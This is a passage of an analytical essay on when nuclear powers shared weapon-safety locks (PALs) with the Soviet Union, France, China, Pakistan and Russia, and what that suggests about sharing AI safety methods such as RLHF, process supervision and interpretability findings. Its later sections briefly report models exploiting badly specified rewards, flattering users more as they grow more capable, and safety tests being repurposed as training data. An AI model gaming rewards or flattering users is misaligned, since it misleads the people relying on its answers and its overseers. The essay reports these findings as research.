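None of these steps required the Soviet Union to agree to anything or to offer anything in return. They also fell well short of a technology transfer, since telling another country that a device exists and sharing an article about it doesn't supply the device. Some accounts nevertheless say that the United States offered the Soviet Union its PAL technology in 1971. The two governments did sign an agreement that year on reducing the risk of nuclear war. Each promised to maintain and improve its own arrangements against accidental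 or unauthorized use, as it thought necessary, but the agreement didn't require either side to share PAL technology.

American law would have made a real transfer very difficult in any case. Holifield explained to Lemnitzer that before sharing nuclear information even with an ally, the president had to determine that the ally could keep it secure, and that the agreement then had to sit before Congress for a set period. A president would have been very unlikely to make that determination about the Soviet Union.

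RAND also concludes from the PAL case that a record of contact between experts can be critical to later cooperation. The events of 1961 to 1963 only weakly support this. The Pugwash scientists had such a record, but a magazine article and a public speech required no prior relationship. Contact would matter much more for a method too complicated to explain in a speech.

### The argument in Washington

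American officials disagreed about whether to tell the Soviets about permissive action links. Those in favour pointed to the risk of unauthorized use, which looked much more serious after the Cuban missile crisis. In October 1962 the Soviet Union had nuclear weapons in Cuba, thousands of miles from Moscow, during a confrontation with American forces. The threat of retaliation might restrain Soviet leaders, but it offered less protection against an officer who fired without their permission.

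Two of the purposes on Wiesner's list applied to Soviet weapons as directly as to American ones. A lone madman with a Soviet missile, or a Soviet unit that panicked in a crisis, could start a war that neither government wanted. The United States therefore had a selfish interest in the safety of Soviet weapons, whereas Germany had no such interest in the safety of American pilots when they were crashing at home.

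Opponents argued that safer weapons might allow Moscow to put its forces on full alert. A government that doesn't trust its officers can store its warheads away from the missiles. This slows a launch, but it also keeps a rogue commander from firing a nuclear weapon. With a reliable lock, the same government could leave warheads on missiles that were ready to launch.

This is an example of risk compensation, and the Americans had evidence of it in their own policy. Kennedy had halted the spread of weapons to the allies because custody was so weak. PALs then let the United States disperse its weapons more widely in Europe while keeping control of them. Locks could plausibly have a similar effect on Soviet policy.

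McNaughton said in his speech that time was the classic protection against errors of judgement, and that each side's fear of a surprise attack was reducing that time. His solution was to reach a situation in which at least one side could safely wait. A lock on a Soviet missile makes an unauthorized launch less likely, so sharing PALs could lower the risk of war by accident. But if the lock also persuades Moscow to keep more missiles ready to fire, American leaders have less time to judge whether an attack is coming, which could raise the risk of war by miscalculation.

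The opponents had a strong case if Soviet leaders would have kept their warheads in storage without locks, but a lock could only help if they meant to put their missiles on alert anyway. Soviet missiles did become much quicker to launch over the next decade or so. That doesn't prove the opponents right, because new fuels and protected silos are enough to explain the change.

The other objection was political. Soon after the Cuban crisis, the public might have concluded that the government was giving nuclear secrets to the enemy. Sharing only unclassified material partly answered this objection, since officials could truthfully say they hadn't revealed any secrets. But it also limited the help to information that could safely be published in an American newspaper.

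That may have been most of what mattered for a PAL. Thomas Schelling, an economist and nuclear strategist who advised the American government, remarked on how simple the concept was. Soviet engineers could already build nuclear warheads and missiles, so once they knew that a weapon could have a switch that stayed open until someone entered a number, they could presumably design one themselves. The most useful information the United States could give them was that it considered such locks practical and worth the trouble.

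### Did the Soviet Union adopt the locks because of this?

The Soviet Union eventually had locks of this kind. Historians cite an article by General Vladimir Tolubko, a senior commander of its missile forces, as evidence of them. Stephen Meyer, an American political scientist who studied how the Soviet Union managed its nuclear forces, also provided evidence.

Neither source is conclusive. A Soviet commander writing for publication had a strong reason to assure readers that his missiles were under control, whether or not they were. Meyer was studying a very secretive system from the outside and couldn't inspect Soviet warheads.

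Better evidence came from the collapse of the Soviet Union in 1991, which left the world's third-largest nuclear arsenal on Ukrainian territory. Ukraine had physical control of the weapons but couldn't operate them, because they depended on electronic PALs and a command system that Russia controlled. This was close to the hardest case on Wiesner's list, a weapon that is supposed to stay unusable after another country takes possession of it. The episode doesn't show how long the locks would have kept Ukrainian engineers from using the weapons, since Ukraine agreed in 1994 to give them up.

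It is much harder to show that American information caused the Soviets to adopt locks. The Communist Party had always watched its officers closely, so a device that let political leaders block a launch would have appealed to it without any prompting from Washington. The concept was easy to share because it was simple, and for the same reason Soviet engineers could have thought of it themselves. They had plenty of time to do so, since the Ukrainian evidence dates from almost thirty years after McNaughton's speech.

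The existence of Soviet locks is consistent with either American influence or a programme that began independently. Soviet records could settle the question if they showed when the work began and what prompted it. A start soon after the 1963 meetings, with documents that mention the American example, would be good evidence of influence. If the work was already under way in 1961, that would suggest the Americans had at most encouraged it.

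Despite this uncertainty, telling the Soviets was a reasonable bet because it carried so little risk. Soviet engineers might soon have thought of such a simple concept themselves and built locks a year or two later anyway, which limits the benefit of telling them. But the disclosure added almost nothing to Soviet capabilities, and the main risk was that Moscow would raise its alert level. The case therefore supports sharing a safety idea when it is simple and reveals almost nothing else, but it offers little guidance on methods that are risky to share.

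### France and negative guidance

The United States went further with France, an ally that had tested its first nuclear weapon in 1960. In the early 1970s the American government began secretly helping the French nuclear programme, and the help covered PALs among other subjects. Richard Ullman, a political scientist at Princeton University, revealed the arrangement in his 1989 article *The Covert French Connection*.

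American law restricted what officials could tell France about nuclear weapons. To get around this, French scientists briefed American scientists on their own design work, and the Americans told them when they were on the wrong track. This method became known as negative guidance, and it meant the Americans didn't have to supply a design.

Even so, the method can convey a lot of information. Suppose that French engineers have eight possible designs for a lock, only one of which works, and that each takes six months to build and test. Working alone and in random order, they would need 4.5 attempts on average, or 27 months. If the Americans warn them off each wrong design before they build it, they need only six months, which is 21 months less, even though they receive no drawings.

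Negative guidance protects the sharer in two ways. The recipient must be skilled enough to come up with a good design itself, so the sharer can't accidentally teach a beginner to build the whole device. The recipient also has to reveal its own work before it gets any help, so the sharer learns something about its programme. The French could accept this from an ally, but a rival might not want to show the United States how it protects its weapons, especially if some of its designs have flaws.

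However, the method doesn't separate safety from capability. By Ullman's account, the secret American help also extended to French missiles and warheads. An expert who can tell a visitor that a lock won't work can just as easily say the same about a warhead, and save the visitor just as much time.

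## Why did later cases with China, Pakistan and Russia end differently?

In the early 1960s the United States told the Soviet Union about coded locks for nuclear weapons. Thirty years later it refused to help China with such locks, although Chinese scientists kept asking. It also refused Pakistan. In the same period, American engineers worked with Russia on warhead safety equipment far more elaborate than anything McNaughton had described in Michigan.

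The most experienced nuclear powers have a selfish reason to help the others prevent accidents, but they have done so only some of the time. In *Keep your enemies safer*, the political scientist Jeffrey Ding (2024) tried to explain why by comparing four cases: the Soviet Union in 1961–1963, China in 1990–1999, Pakistan in 1998–2003 and Russia in 1994–2007. Drawing on archives and 20 interviews, he concluded that one country can transfer a complex safety device to another only where their engineers already have a record of working together.

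### Why complicated devices need acquaintances

A speech is enough to pass on the idea of a coded switch, but to fit a modern lock deep inside a warhead, the helpers need to know roughly what surrounds it, and the warhead's owners have to tell them. Much of the skill is tacit, so the two groups also have to talk at length, and each conversation risks revealing something that one side wants to keep secret.

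Engineers who have worked together before know which questions the other side will refuse to answer and how to solve a problem without asking those questions. Their governments have also seen them do this. Without that history, an official who has to approve the contact can't tell a harmless explanation from a damaging one, so the safe decision is to refuse.

Ding's theory therefore has two variables, which give four combinations:

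| | Little technical cooperation beforehand | Strong technical cooperation beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| **Simple technology** | Shared (Soviet Union, 1961–1963) | Sharing expected, but none of the four cases falls here |
| **Complex technology** | Withheld (China, 1990–1999; Pakistan, 1998–2003) | Shared (Russia, 1994–2007) |

### China keeps asking

China had already asked the United States for help with PALs in 1982, about eight years before Ding's case begins. Siegfried Hecker, a former director of Los Alamos, the American nuclear weapons laboratory, describes the request in *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* (2026). Harold Agnew was visiting the Chinese test site at Lop Nur when his hosts made the request. Agnew had suggested an electronic lock to Congress's atomic energy committee two decades earlier and had later run Los Alamos himself. He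 took the request back to Washington, but the Department of Energy refused, saying the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) didn't allow it. Agnew thought this very short-sighted.

The requests resumed in 1990 through Danny Stillman, who ran the Los Alamos division that analysed foreign nuclear programmes. He made nine trips to China by the summer of 1999 and saw nearly all of its secret weapons facilities. Coll (2001) reports in *The Man Inside China's Bomb Labs* that Stillman recalled the Chinese asking for PALs on every trip. They told him that splits in their military during the Tiananmen crisis of 1989 had shown them the danger of unauthorised use of a weapon. Congress had earlier feared the same danger from a colonel's revolt in Europe.

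The United States debated the request and turned it down. *U.S. Secretly Aids Pakistan in Guarding Nuclear Arms* (Sanger and Broad, 2007) reports that experts in the Clinton administration feared the technology would improve Chinese warheads and give China insights into American ones. In AI terms, the first fear is capability spillover and the second is exposure of the sharer's own systems. Ding describes the second as a fear that the United States would teach China to "pick U.S. nuclear locks".

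Whether the refusal fits Ding's theory depends on which locks China wanted. Ding treats them as Category F, the most advanced kind, which would make the refusal fit. But Coll reports that the Chinese asked for older PAL technology so that the transfer wouldn't endanger American weapons. If so, the request was much closer to the simple technology in the upper row of the table, where the theory predicts sharing, and China still didn't get it. One could fairly reply that even an old lock is a device and not just an idea, so handing it over would have gone further than anything the Soviets received. But that means the two outcomes differ partly because the requests differed.

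On his nine trips, Stillman and his hosts talked but didn't build anything together, so the trips weren't the kind of cooperation that Ding says was missing. An intelligence officer also debriefed Stillman after each trip, and Stillman said that the Americans "got a whole lot" compared with what they might have given away.

Hecker wanted to go further. In a 1994 paper for the Department of Energy, he and his colleagues concluded that China had built its arsenal mainly for reliability and relied on careful handling to keep it safe. The warheads apparently lacked explosives that are hard to set off by accident. They also apparently lacked one-point safety, which means that a warhead won't produce a significant nuclear explosion if its conventional explosive goes off at any single point. Chinese scientists had said they were interested in working on weapon safety. Hecker proposed starting with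 basic science, to build trust, and including weapon safety among the first areas of work.

The State Department approved cooperation only on nonproliferation and on safeguarding nuclear material, and officials from six agencies and White House offices supervised it. The laboratories held workshops from 1996, began joint projects in 1997 and spent a week in Beijing in June 1998 demonstrating systems for protecting and tracking nuclear material. In Hecker's view, the Americans lost the close ties they had begun to form with Chinese weapons scientists because of this supervision.

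In 1999 a congressional committee under Representative Christopher Cox reported that China had stolen design information on America's most advanced warheads. The cooperation between the weapons laboratories stopped. A panel under Admiral David Jeremiah, reporting to the director of Central Intelligence, agreed that China had obtained secrets through espionage, but thought it had more likely used them to inform its own designs than to copy American ones. The panel also said that scientific contacts might be valuable for safety. Hecker says that the government ignored this.

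An attempt to restart the programme a few years later failed over the wording of a letter. General Qian Shaojun, who oversaw China's weapons research, wanted the Americans to state in writing that the earlier cooperation had been legal and mutually beneficial. Linton Brooks, who ran the American nuclear weapons agency, could get the Bush administration to agree to "legal" but not to "mutually beneficial". Civilian work continued, and before the 2008 Beijing Olympics it improved protection at 11 facilities whose radioactive sources totalled 7 million curies. This official channel has since closed too, derailed by strategic competition according to NTI (2026), an American organisation that works to reduce nuclear danger. Experts from the two countries still met for a Track II dialogue near Beijing in July 2026.

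### Pakistan gets fences

Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in 1998, and American officials debated helping to secure them that year and again after the attacks of 11 September 2001. In 1998 the Clinton administration still hoped to persuade Pakistan to give up its arsenal. By 2001 officials worried that the Taliban or another extremist group would get hold of a weapon, and many of the government's nuclear experts wanted to offer PALs. Sanger and Broad report that the Bush administration decided legal restrictions prevented it from doing so. Some officials also thought that Pakistan would learn too much about American weapons from PALs.

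The administration gave simpler help, worth almost $100 million over six years. It paid for fences, surveillance systems, helicopters, night-vision goggles, equipment for detecting and tracking nuclear material, and training in the United States for Pakistani staff. The Stimson Center, a research organisation in Washington, describes this as an attempt to repeat the Nunn-Lugar programme, under which the United States helped the former Soviet republics secure or destroy their weapons.

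Pakistan's officers were suspicious even of this help, because they believed the Americans really wanted to find out where the weapons were and how to disable them. They were often unwilling to show where or how they used the equipment, and the training centre was nowhere near complete in 2007, the year it was supposed to open. A former official involved in the programme said "you are never sure what you really accomplished".

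The same suspicion was even stronger with PALs. Pakistani officials feared that an American-made lock might contain a secret "kill switch" that would let Washington disable the weapon. They had reason to be careful, since a country that relies on its bombs to deter an attack would be in danger if it learned during a war that another country could disable them.

This fear is hard to remove. To be sure that a lock contains no kill switch, the recipient has to take it apart and understand every component, which would reveal what the sharer hoped to protect. Sharing only an idea avoids this problem, because a country that hears about coded locks and builds its own knows what is inside them. A simple method that can be shared as an idea therefore worries both sides less. This is one reason for the pattern in Ding's table that doesn't depend on whether the engineers know each other.

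The American worry that locks would lead Pakistan to keep its weapons at higher readiness also had some basis. *Pakistan's Nuclear Weapons*, a study for Congress by Kerr and Nikitin (2007), says that Pakistan reportedly stored the nuclear cores apart from the explosives, and both apart from the missiles and aircraft, so a thief would have had to raid more than one place. If Pakistan had responded to the locks by assembling its warheads, it would have lost this crude but working safeguard.

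Declassifying basic information about PALs would have been easier, and close to what the United States had done in the 1960s. Lewis (2007), in *No PALs For Paks*, recalls a friend's article that argued for this in 1999, the year of General Musharraf's coup. With that information, Pakistan could have designed its own locks without having to trust an American device.

### Russia and the joint work

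In Russia's case, the two sides had begun to build trust before the Soviet Union collapsed. Ding traces this trust to the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, in which Soviet and American scientists measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites. They needed the measurements to check a treaty limit on the size of tests. Each team had to bring instruments to a site its government had spent decades trying to observe from a distance, and the two teams had to agree on what the instruments were allowed to record.

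After the Soviet collapse, the Russian nuclear laboratories were short of money, and American officials feared that warheads, bomb material or experts might go missing. Hecker first visited the Russian counterpart of Los Alamos in 1992, and the two countries' weapons laboratories soon began a programme of joint work. From 1994, the Warhead Safety and Security Exchange provided a formal channel for work on the weapons themselves. Its results included a monitoring system called TOBOS, Ding's main example of a complex safety technology that the United States did share.

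Sanger and Broad report that the United States and Russia declassified some warhead information to share safety and security knowledge more quickly. No one did the same for China, and Hecker's colleagues complained at the time that the Chinese programme would look nothing like the Russian one.

### Law, politics and a different Russia

Three other explanations compete with Ding's. One came from the officials who refused to help China in the 1980s and Pakistan in 2001, who said the law forbade it. This is plausible for Pakistan. The NPT forbids nuclear powers to help any "non-nuclear-weapon State" make or acquire nuclear weapons, and it classifies Pakistan as one, however many bombs it has, because Pakistan had not tested a weapon before 1967. In a 2007 interview, Agnew still called the secrecy argument "nonsense" and wanted to help any country that acquired nuclear weapons.

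For China the legal argument is much weaker. China tested its first bomb in October 1964, so it counts as a nuclear-weapon state under the treaty, and the ban on assistance doesn't cover it. The treaty also forbids giving nuclear weapons to anyone, but that ban doesn't cover locks. The American Atomic Energy Act was a more serious obstacle, because it restricts the sharing of weapon design information even with allies. But the government got around the Act when it wanted to, through negative guidance for France and declassification for Russia. The law made sharing harder, but it doesn't explain why officials shared in some cases and not in others.

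Domestic politics explains some of what happened with China. The Cox report ended the laboratory programme, and its influence was still strong enough in 2006 to keep the words "mutually beneficial" out of a letter. But the report can't explain why Washington refused to share PALs, because by the mid-1990s China had already given up on getting them from Washington and turned to Russia. Fear of espionage and concern about Chinese links to missile and nuclear programmes in Pakistan and North Korea were already common in Washington before the report. Hecker names both as reasons why officials kept the laboratory programme so narrow.

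Political distrust may have both kept Chinese and American engineers from working together and led officials to refuse the locks. If so, the lack of cooperation may not have caused the refusal, which is a problem for Ding's theory. The engineers had time to cooperate, but they weren't allowed to do anything substantial together. Los Alamos hosted its first Chinese delegation in 1978, sixteen years before the Chinese programme won approval, whereas only six years separate the Joint Verification Experiment from the warhead exchange with Russia.

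Russia is the simplest case. In 1994 it was no longer the enemy that the Soviet Union had been, and neglect had made its weapons more dangerous to others. By the break-even rule, that made Russia a good candidate for help, whether or not the engineers knew each other. Its turmoil raised the chance of theft or accident, and the harm from spillover was small because, by Hecker's figures, the Soviet Union had carried out 715 nuclear tests and had little left to learn, whereas China had carried out 45 and had a great deal to learn. When Hecker visited China in 1994, he also expected to find similar turmoil in its weapons complex, but didn't.

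Pakistan fits this account less well. American experts thought its arsenal was among the most exposed to terrorists, which was a reason to help, but Pakistan had far more to learn from American warhead designers than Russia did. Another reason not to share locks was the risk that they would lead Pakistan to keep its weapons at higher readiness.

### What four cases can settle

Ding needs both of his variables, complexity and cooperation, to account for all four outcomes, and each rests largely on one case. Complexity has to matter because the Soviet Union learned something in 1963 without close cooperation. Cooperation has to matter too, because Russia received help even though the technology was complex. These two cases also differ most from the rest in other ways, since the Soviets received only an idea and the Russian case came after the Soviet Union had dissolved.

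Case studies can show what people were thinking when they decided, which a count of four cases can't. If officials wrote in 1994 that they trusted the Russian engineers because of 1988, that is evidence for Ding's mechanism even in a single case. His interviews are useful here, though people remember their reasons differently after ten or twenty years. Scientists who took part in exchanges also tend to believe in them. Hecker is a clear example and is open about it.

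A better test would compare groups within one country that had different amounts of cooperation. China's civilian nuclear sector comes close. American laboratories began working with Chinese specialists on nuclear safeguards in 1984, and by July 1994 five Chinese scientists had completed long stays at American laboratories. Hecker says that this group formed the foundation of China's safeguards system. The civilian cooperation resumed within a few years of the Cox report, while the weapons scientists mostly stayed uninvolved. So in the same country and under the same political pressures, Chinese specialists did acquire difficult know-how where they had worked side by side with Americans. But methods of keeping track of nuclear material are also much less sensitive than information about the inside of a warhead, which could explain the result equally well.

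I think a record of joint work probably makes a complex transfer possible once a government wants it, but there is little sign that joint work can create that interest.

### How far the comparison reaches AI

RAND cites the same cases in advising the United States to engage with Chinese AI experts now. It says a lack of earlier engagement hindered cooperation with China and Pakistan, even though circumstances favoured sharing. Hecker's history suggests a narrower lesson for China, where meetings, dinners and laboratory tours had gone on for years. If AI follows the same pattern, more conferences won't be enough to prepare the United States and China for a difficult transfer. They would have to complete a modest technical project together, as the United States and the Soviet Union did in 1988.

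The larger problem is that alignment, unlike a PAL, isn't a separate part that the sharer can send over. A PAL leaves the bomb's power unchanged, and engineers could add the early locks to weapons they had already built. Training a chatbot to follow instructions and refuse dangerous requests changes the weights that produce all its answers, including the harmless ones, and the trained model is the product that customers pay for.

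Even with nuclear weapons, safety help could be kept separate from weapons help only when the safeguards stayed out of the warhead's design. In 1994 Chinese scientists told Hecker's delegation that they needed a few more nuclear tests to make their weapons safer. They did use the tests for safety, and in July 1996 claimed success with explosives that are harder to set off by accident. But Hecker also cites research by Hui Zhang of Harvard that found the same tests gave China smaller, lighter warheads, including the principles that later let it put several on one missile. An American who had helped make those designs safer would have found it very hard to avoid helping with the rest. Alignment training is more like this work on the warhead than like the lock.

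China asked for permissive action links (PALs) because its leaders feared losing control of their own weapons. An AI developer has a similar reason to want a model that obeys it, but less reason to want limits that mainly protect foreigners, such as a refusal to help a customer attack computers in another country. The nuclear cases offer little guidance on persuading a recipient to adopt a safeguard it doesn't want, because a PAL serves the government that installs it.

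Civil nuclear power and aviation might be closer parallels to AI, since companies sell reactors and aircraft, and safety is part of what the customer buys. Ding has since turned to these industries. Schmidt Sciences, which funds his work, quotes him as saying that the project began with a puzzling finding that China has a remarkable safety record in both and often leads the world. Hecker credits cooperation with the United States for China's modern nuclear regulatory system. He also writes that China is now building as much reactor capacity as the rest of the world combined, while the United States has lost much of its expertise in building reactors. Safety help didn't cause all of that, but the United States did not keep its lead after sharing.

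Ding's theory contains a dilemma that applies directly to AI. The networks of engineers that pass safety know-how between countries can also leak secrets. Gary Schmitt, a former White House and congressional intelligence analyst whom Coll interviewed, thought there was "absolutely no way" to hold such exchanges without giving away one's own secrets. Even partial information can help, according to the Jeremiah panel, which thought the stolen secrets had probably sped up China's development of future weapons by letting its designers concentrate on the most promising paths. Negative guidance saved the French effort in the same way.

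Hecker defends the exchanges, but his account of what the Chinese learned from them is more troubling for anyone considering sharing than the espionage stories. He thinks China cared less about particular American designs than about how the United States ran its laboratories, especially how it attracted talented people and tied experiments to computer models. He argues that knowing how to do the work can last indefinitely, while a stolen design goes out of date. China then rebuilt its weapons laboratories along American lines.

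An AI laboratory has a great deal of this kind of knowledge, and its secrets go out of date faster than a warhead design does. Engineers visiting to learn how it tests models for dangerous behaviour would also see how it chooses experiments and how quickly it abandons failed ones. In the 1990s, American officials limited what Chinese weapons scientists could learn in this way by confining cooperation to safeguards and accounting. The same restriction kept the scientists from building the trust that, if Ding is right, they needed to share anything more difficult.

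## Do methods that make models behave also make them more capable?

Alignment training, unlike a permissive action link (PAL), alters the system it is meant to control, so a method that makes a model behave may also make it more capable. In RAND's commentary, Karson Elmgren describes three ways this can happen. Some methods are dual-use from the start because the same training makes a model safer and more useful. Developers can repurpose other safety tools, for instance by training a model on the tasks meant to test it. A safety finding can also give other researchers an idea for a better system, even if the finding itself doesn't improve a model.

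### Learning from human ratings

RAND uses reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) as its example of a dual-use method, as do Bucknall and colleagues. InstructGPT, which OpenAI made from its 2020 language model GPT-3, was an early large test of RLHF. GPT-3 had learned to predict the next word on web pages, which isn't the same as doing what a user asks. When researchers asked it in French for a story about a frog that travels to ancient Greece, it produced three more requests for stories.

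*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes how OpenAI changed this with the help of about 40 contractors. The contractors wrote good answers to a set of prompts, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate them. The contractors then ranked different answers to the same prompt, and the researchers used these rankings to train a separate reward model, which predicts how much a person would like an answer. Finally, the researchers trained GPT-3 on about 31,000 prompts to produce answers that the reward model scored highly.

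In 85 percent of comparisons, the contractors preferred the new model's answers to GPT-3's. They also preferred a version with 1.3 billion weights to the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. On tasks where the answer had to stick to a supplied text, the share of answers with invented information fell from 41 to 21 percent. Training the large version took only about 65 petaflop/s-days of computing (one petaflop/s-day is a thousand trillion operations a second for a day), against 3,640 for GPT-3.

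By that measure the spillover is very large, since people preferred a model trained this way to one without the training that was a hundred times larger. But the same training lowered GPT-3's scores on several public tests, including reading comprehension and translation from French to English. Both results make sense if GPT-3 already had most of the ability and human feedback made it easier to use. In one example, GPT-3 correctly explained what a piece of computer code did only about half the time, while InstructGPT answered such questions more reliably.

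A rival would still value this highly. Small models cost much less to run than large ones, so a country short of advanced chips gains a lot if its small models become pleasant to use. But the small InstructGPT knew less than GPT-3, and a rival couldn't use this method to make up for knowledge the underlying model lacks.

The training method was also only part of what made InstructGPT good. For comparison, the researchers trained GPT-3 on two public collections of instructions and answers. InstructGPT beat a simpler baseline 73 percent of the time, while the models trained on the public collections beat it only 27 and 30 percent of the time. InstructGPT had learned from customers' requests and from contractors whom OpenAI had screened and coached. Someone sharing the method could therefore withhold the data, and the recipient would have to collect its own.

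OpenAI published a description of the method and used much the same one for ChatGPT later in 2022. By 2024 many developers, including Alibaba in China, had released models trained to follow instructions, so there is little left to decide about sharing the basic idea of RLHF.

### Marking the working

Developers can train a model to reason by rewarding a correct final answer, which is called outcome supervision, or by rewarding each correct step, which is called process supervision. Outcome supervision can reward faulty reasoning, just as a teacher who checks only the answer to a sum will give full marks to a student who made two mistakes that cancel out. Process supervision is like reading the student's working, where the teacher will find both mistakes.

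Process supervision, which rewards the steps of a model's reasoning, began with safety in mind. A model rewarded only for its answer may learn whatever trick produces it, including ones its developers would never accept. Rewarding the steps encourages reasoning that people can follow and have approved. An earlier comparison on primary school arithmetic problems found that the two kinds of supervision led to about equally good answers.

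In *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI tried again with harder mathematics and far more human feedback. Labellers marked about 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions, and the researchers used these marks to train a reward model built on GPT-4. The reward model estimates the chance that each step is correct, then multiplies the estimates to score the solution. A ten-step solution with a 95 percent chance at every step scores about 60 percent. If one of those steps drops to 10 percent, the score falls to about 6 percent.

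Another model then wrote many solutions to each problem, and the reward model picked the one it scored highest. This solved 78.2 percent of 500 test problems. On 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, which the models couldn't have seen in training, picking from 100 solutions gave these results:

| Way of choosing among the solutions | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Most common answer | 61.3% |
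| Reward model trained on final answers | 63.8% |
| Reward model trained on steps | 72.9% |

The two reward models in this table were trained on different sets of solutions, so some of the gap could come from the data. The researchers therefore ran a smaller experiment in which only the kind of supervision differed. Process supervision performed clearly better, whatever the amount of data. They concluded that in mathematics it has a "negative alignment tax". An alignment tax is the performance a developer gives up for safety, so a negative one means that the safer method performs better.

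*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) lists the same experiment among ways to improve a trained model, and puts the gain over outcome supervision at about 8 percent. Both descriptions are correct, because a step that a person would reject is often also a mistake. A method for finding such steps therefore improves both safety and accuracy.

The project also shows how easily a developer can repurpose a test. The mathematics problems came from a public collection divided into training and test problems. As the work grew, the researchers moved 4,500 of the test problems into the training set and kept only 500 for testing. They were open about this, and it did no harm. The change took almost no work, because a problem with a known answer can be used as easily for training as for testing. The same change would be much more worrying in Elmgren's example,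 a test of whether a model can help with cyberattacks.

Other researchers soon looked for ways to avoid the cost of human marking. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes one called Math-Shepherd. From each step, a model finishes the solution several times, and the step's score is the share of attempts that reach the right answer. If six of eight attempts succeed, the step scores 0.75. A later method, PRIME, calculates step rewards from final answers without a separate marking stage.

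These automatic methods still improve capability, but much of the safety argument no longer applies to them. Math-Shepherd gives a step credit if it tends to lead to the right answer, whether or not a person would find the step sound. Whoever shares a safety method can't control which part of it the recipient keeps.

Today's reasoning models shouldn't be traced back to this one safety project, however. Developers commonly reward final answers in mathematics and coding, where a program can easily check them. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), step rewards give more detailed feedback but are harder to collect and, if badly specified, easier for a model to exploit. So process supervision improved capabilities to a limited extent, and other developers could make progress without it.

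### From a finding to a new architecture

Interpretability research can be risky to share because it sometimes helps make models more capable, even though it doesn't train them. The best-documented case began with the way language models predict repeated names. If "Harry Potter" appears in a text and "Harry" appears again later, a model will predict "Potter" next. It can do this even with made-up names that never appeared in its training data.

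*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) traced this behavior to particular parts of the model. Most language models are Transformers, a design built around attention heads, which copy information from earlier words. One head attaches to "Potter" a record that "Harry" came just before it. When "Harry" appears again, a second head, called an induction head, uses that record to find "Potter" and makes it a more likely prediction.

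The finding mattered because induction heads seem to play a large part in how a model learns from its prompt. As *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains, small models get worse at this when researchers disable the heads. The heads also appear suddenly during training, at the same time as the model gets sharply better at learning from its prompt.

Attention is powerful but takes a lot of computation, because the model compares every word with every other. Doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the computation. Another design, the state space model, processes the text in order and keeps a running summary, so its computation grows only slightly faster than the text's length. But state space models were worse at language than models that used attention, and nobody was sure why.

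*Hungry Hungry Hippos* (Fu, Dao and colleagues, 2022) drew on the interpretability work to turn the induction head's job into a short exercise, in which a model must recall the symbol that followed a special marker earlier on. Attention scored 100 percent, while one existing state space model scored 36 percent and another scored 7 percent, barely better than guessing. The gap was smaller on a related exercise in which the model had to match keys with values.

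The researchers concluded from these failures that state space models could not remember what came after a particular event or compare words that are far apart. They designed a new layer, H3, to do both. One part of H3 stores recent symbols, another keeps chosen information for the rest of the text, and multiplying the signals together lets the model make comparisons. H3 scored 100 percent on the marker exercise.

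The layer also worked on ordinary English. The usual measure is perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely words a model is choosing between, so lower is better.

| Model | Perplexity on web text |
|---|---|
| S4D, an existing state space model | 24.9 |
| Gated State Spaces, an existing state space model | 24.0 |
| H3 | 21.0 |
| Transformer | 20.6 |
| Gated State Spaces with two attention layers | 19.8 |
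| H3 with two attention layers | 19.6 |

Fu and colleagues emphasise that H3 with two attention layers beat the Transformer by a point, and that larger versions could write text 2.4 times as fast as a Transformer. But an older design with two attention layers came within 0.2 points of the H3 version, so most of the improvement came from combining attention with another kind of layer. The interpretability finding made a bigger difference in models without attention, where H3 beat the best existing design by three points.

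The influence continued with *Mamba* (2023), which introduced another state space design and tested it on the induction exercise. After training on sequences of 256 symbols, Mamba solved the exercise perfectly on sequences of up to about a million.

Systems like these are no safer than others, as RAND points out, but they are more efficient. Their efficiency helps developers with limited hardware, including those in China who face American export controls on advanced chips. A finding about the internals of American models could therefore weaken those controls, which have nothing to do with safety.

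This kind of spillover is hard to prevent. The finding was public, and the first people to use it worked at American universities. To stop a rival from using it too, the United States would have had to keep a basic discovery from most of its own researchers. It would also have had to guess that a study of how models repeat names would help someone design a faster model. RAND counts only a few such cases, so the average interpretability finding probably gives a rival very little, but nobody can tell in advance which findings will help more.

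### Which safety scores rise with capability?

Three cases can show that spillover happens, but not how common it is. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) asked more broadly whether models that do well on safety tests are simply the more capable ones. The title is their word for presenting capability gains as safety progress.

They collected the scores of 26 chat models on a dozen tests of knowledge and reasoning, and put each test on the same scale. They then looked for the single weighted combination of tests on which the models differed most. If $B$ is the table of scores, with a row for each model and a column for each test, and $PC_1$ is the list of weights, the capability score of model $i$ is

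$$(B \cdot PC_1)_i.$$

This one number accounted for about 71 percent of the variation between the chat models. For each safety test, the researchers then ranked the models by capability and by safety and measured how well the two rankings agreed. Identical rankings give a correlation of 100 percent, unrelated ones about zero, and exactly opposite ones −100 percent. If two rankings of five models differ only in the order of the top two, the correlation is 90 percent.

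For comparison, agreement among the capability tests averaged about 68 percent. The researchers treated anything below 40 percent as low.

| Test | What a good score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Answering questions about long texts | 89% |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82% |
| TruthfulQA | Not repeating common misconceptions | 81% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers people prefer in conversation | 79% |
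| GPQA | Answering very hard science questions | 78% |
| Discrim-Eval | Making decisions without group bias | 33% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resisting tricks to get harmful answers | −31% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Behaving ethically in text-based games | −50% |
| Sycophancy | Not just repeating the user's opinion | −67% |
| WMDP, biology | Lacking knowledge useful for bioweapons | −88% |

The table includes QuALITY and GPQA because researchers use them to study scalable oversight, or how people could supervise AI systems that know more than they do. Ren and colleagues argue that this work often ends up improving models' question answering, and that the term "scalable oversight" increasingly refers to process supervision and making models better at mathematics.

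More capable models did better on written tests of right and wrong, but they didn't behave better in the games and were more likely to flatter the user. The written tests measure knowledge of what is right, and larger models have more of that knowledge. Ren and colleagues warn against turning this into a general rule, because verbal arguments about which test scores would rise with capability often turned out wrong.

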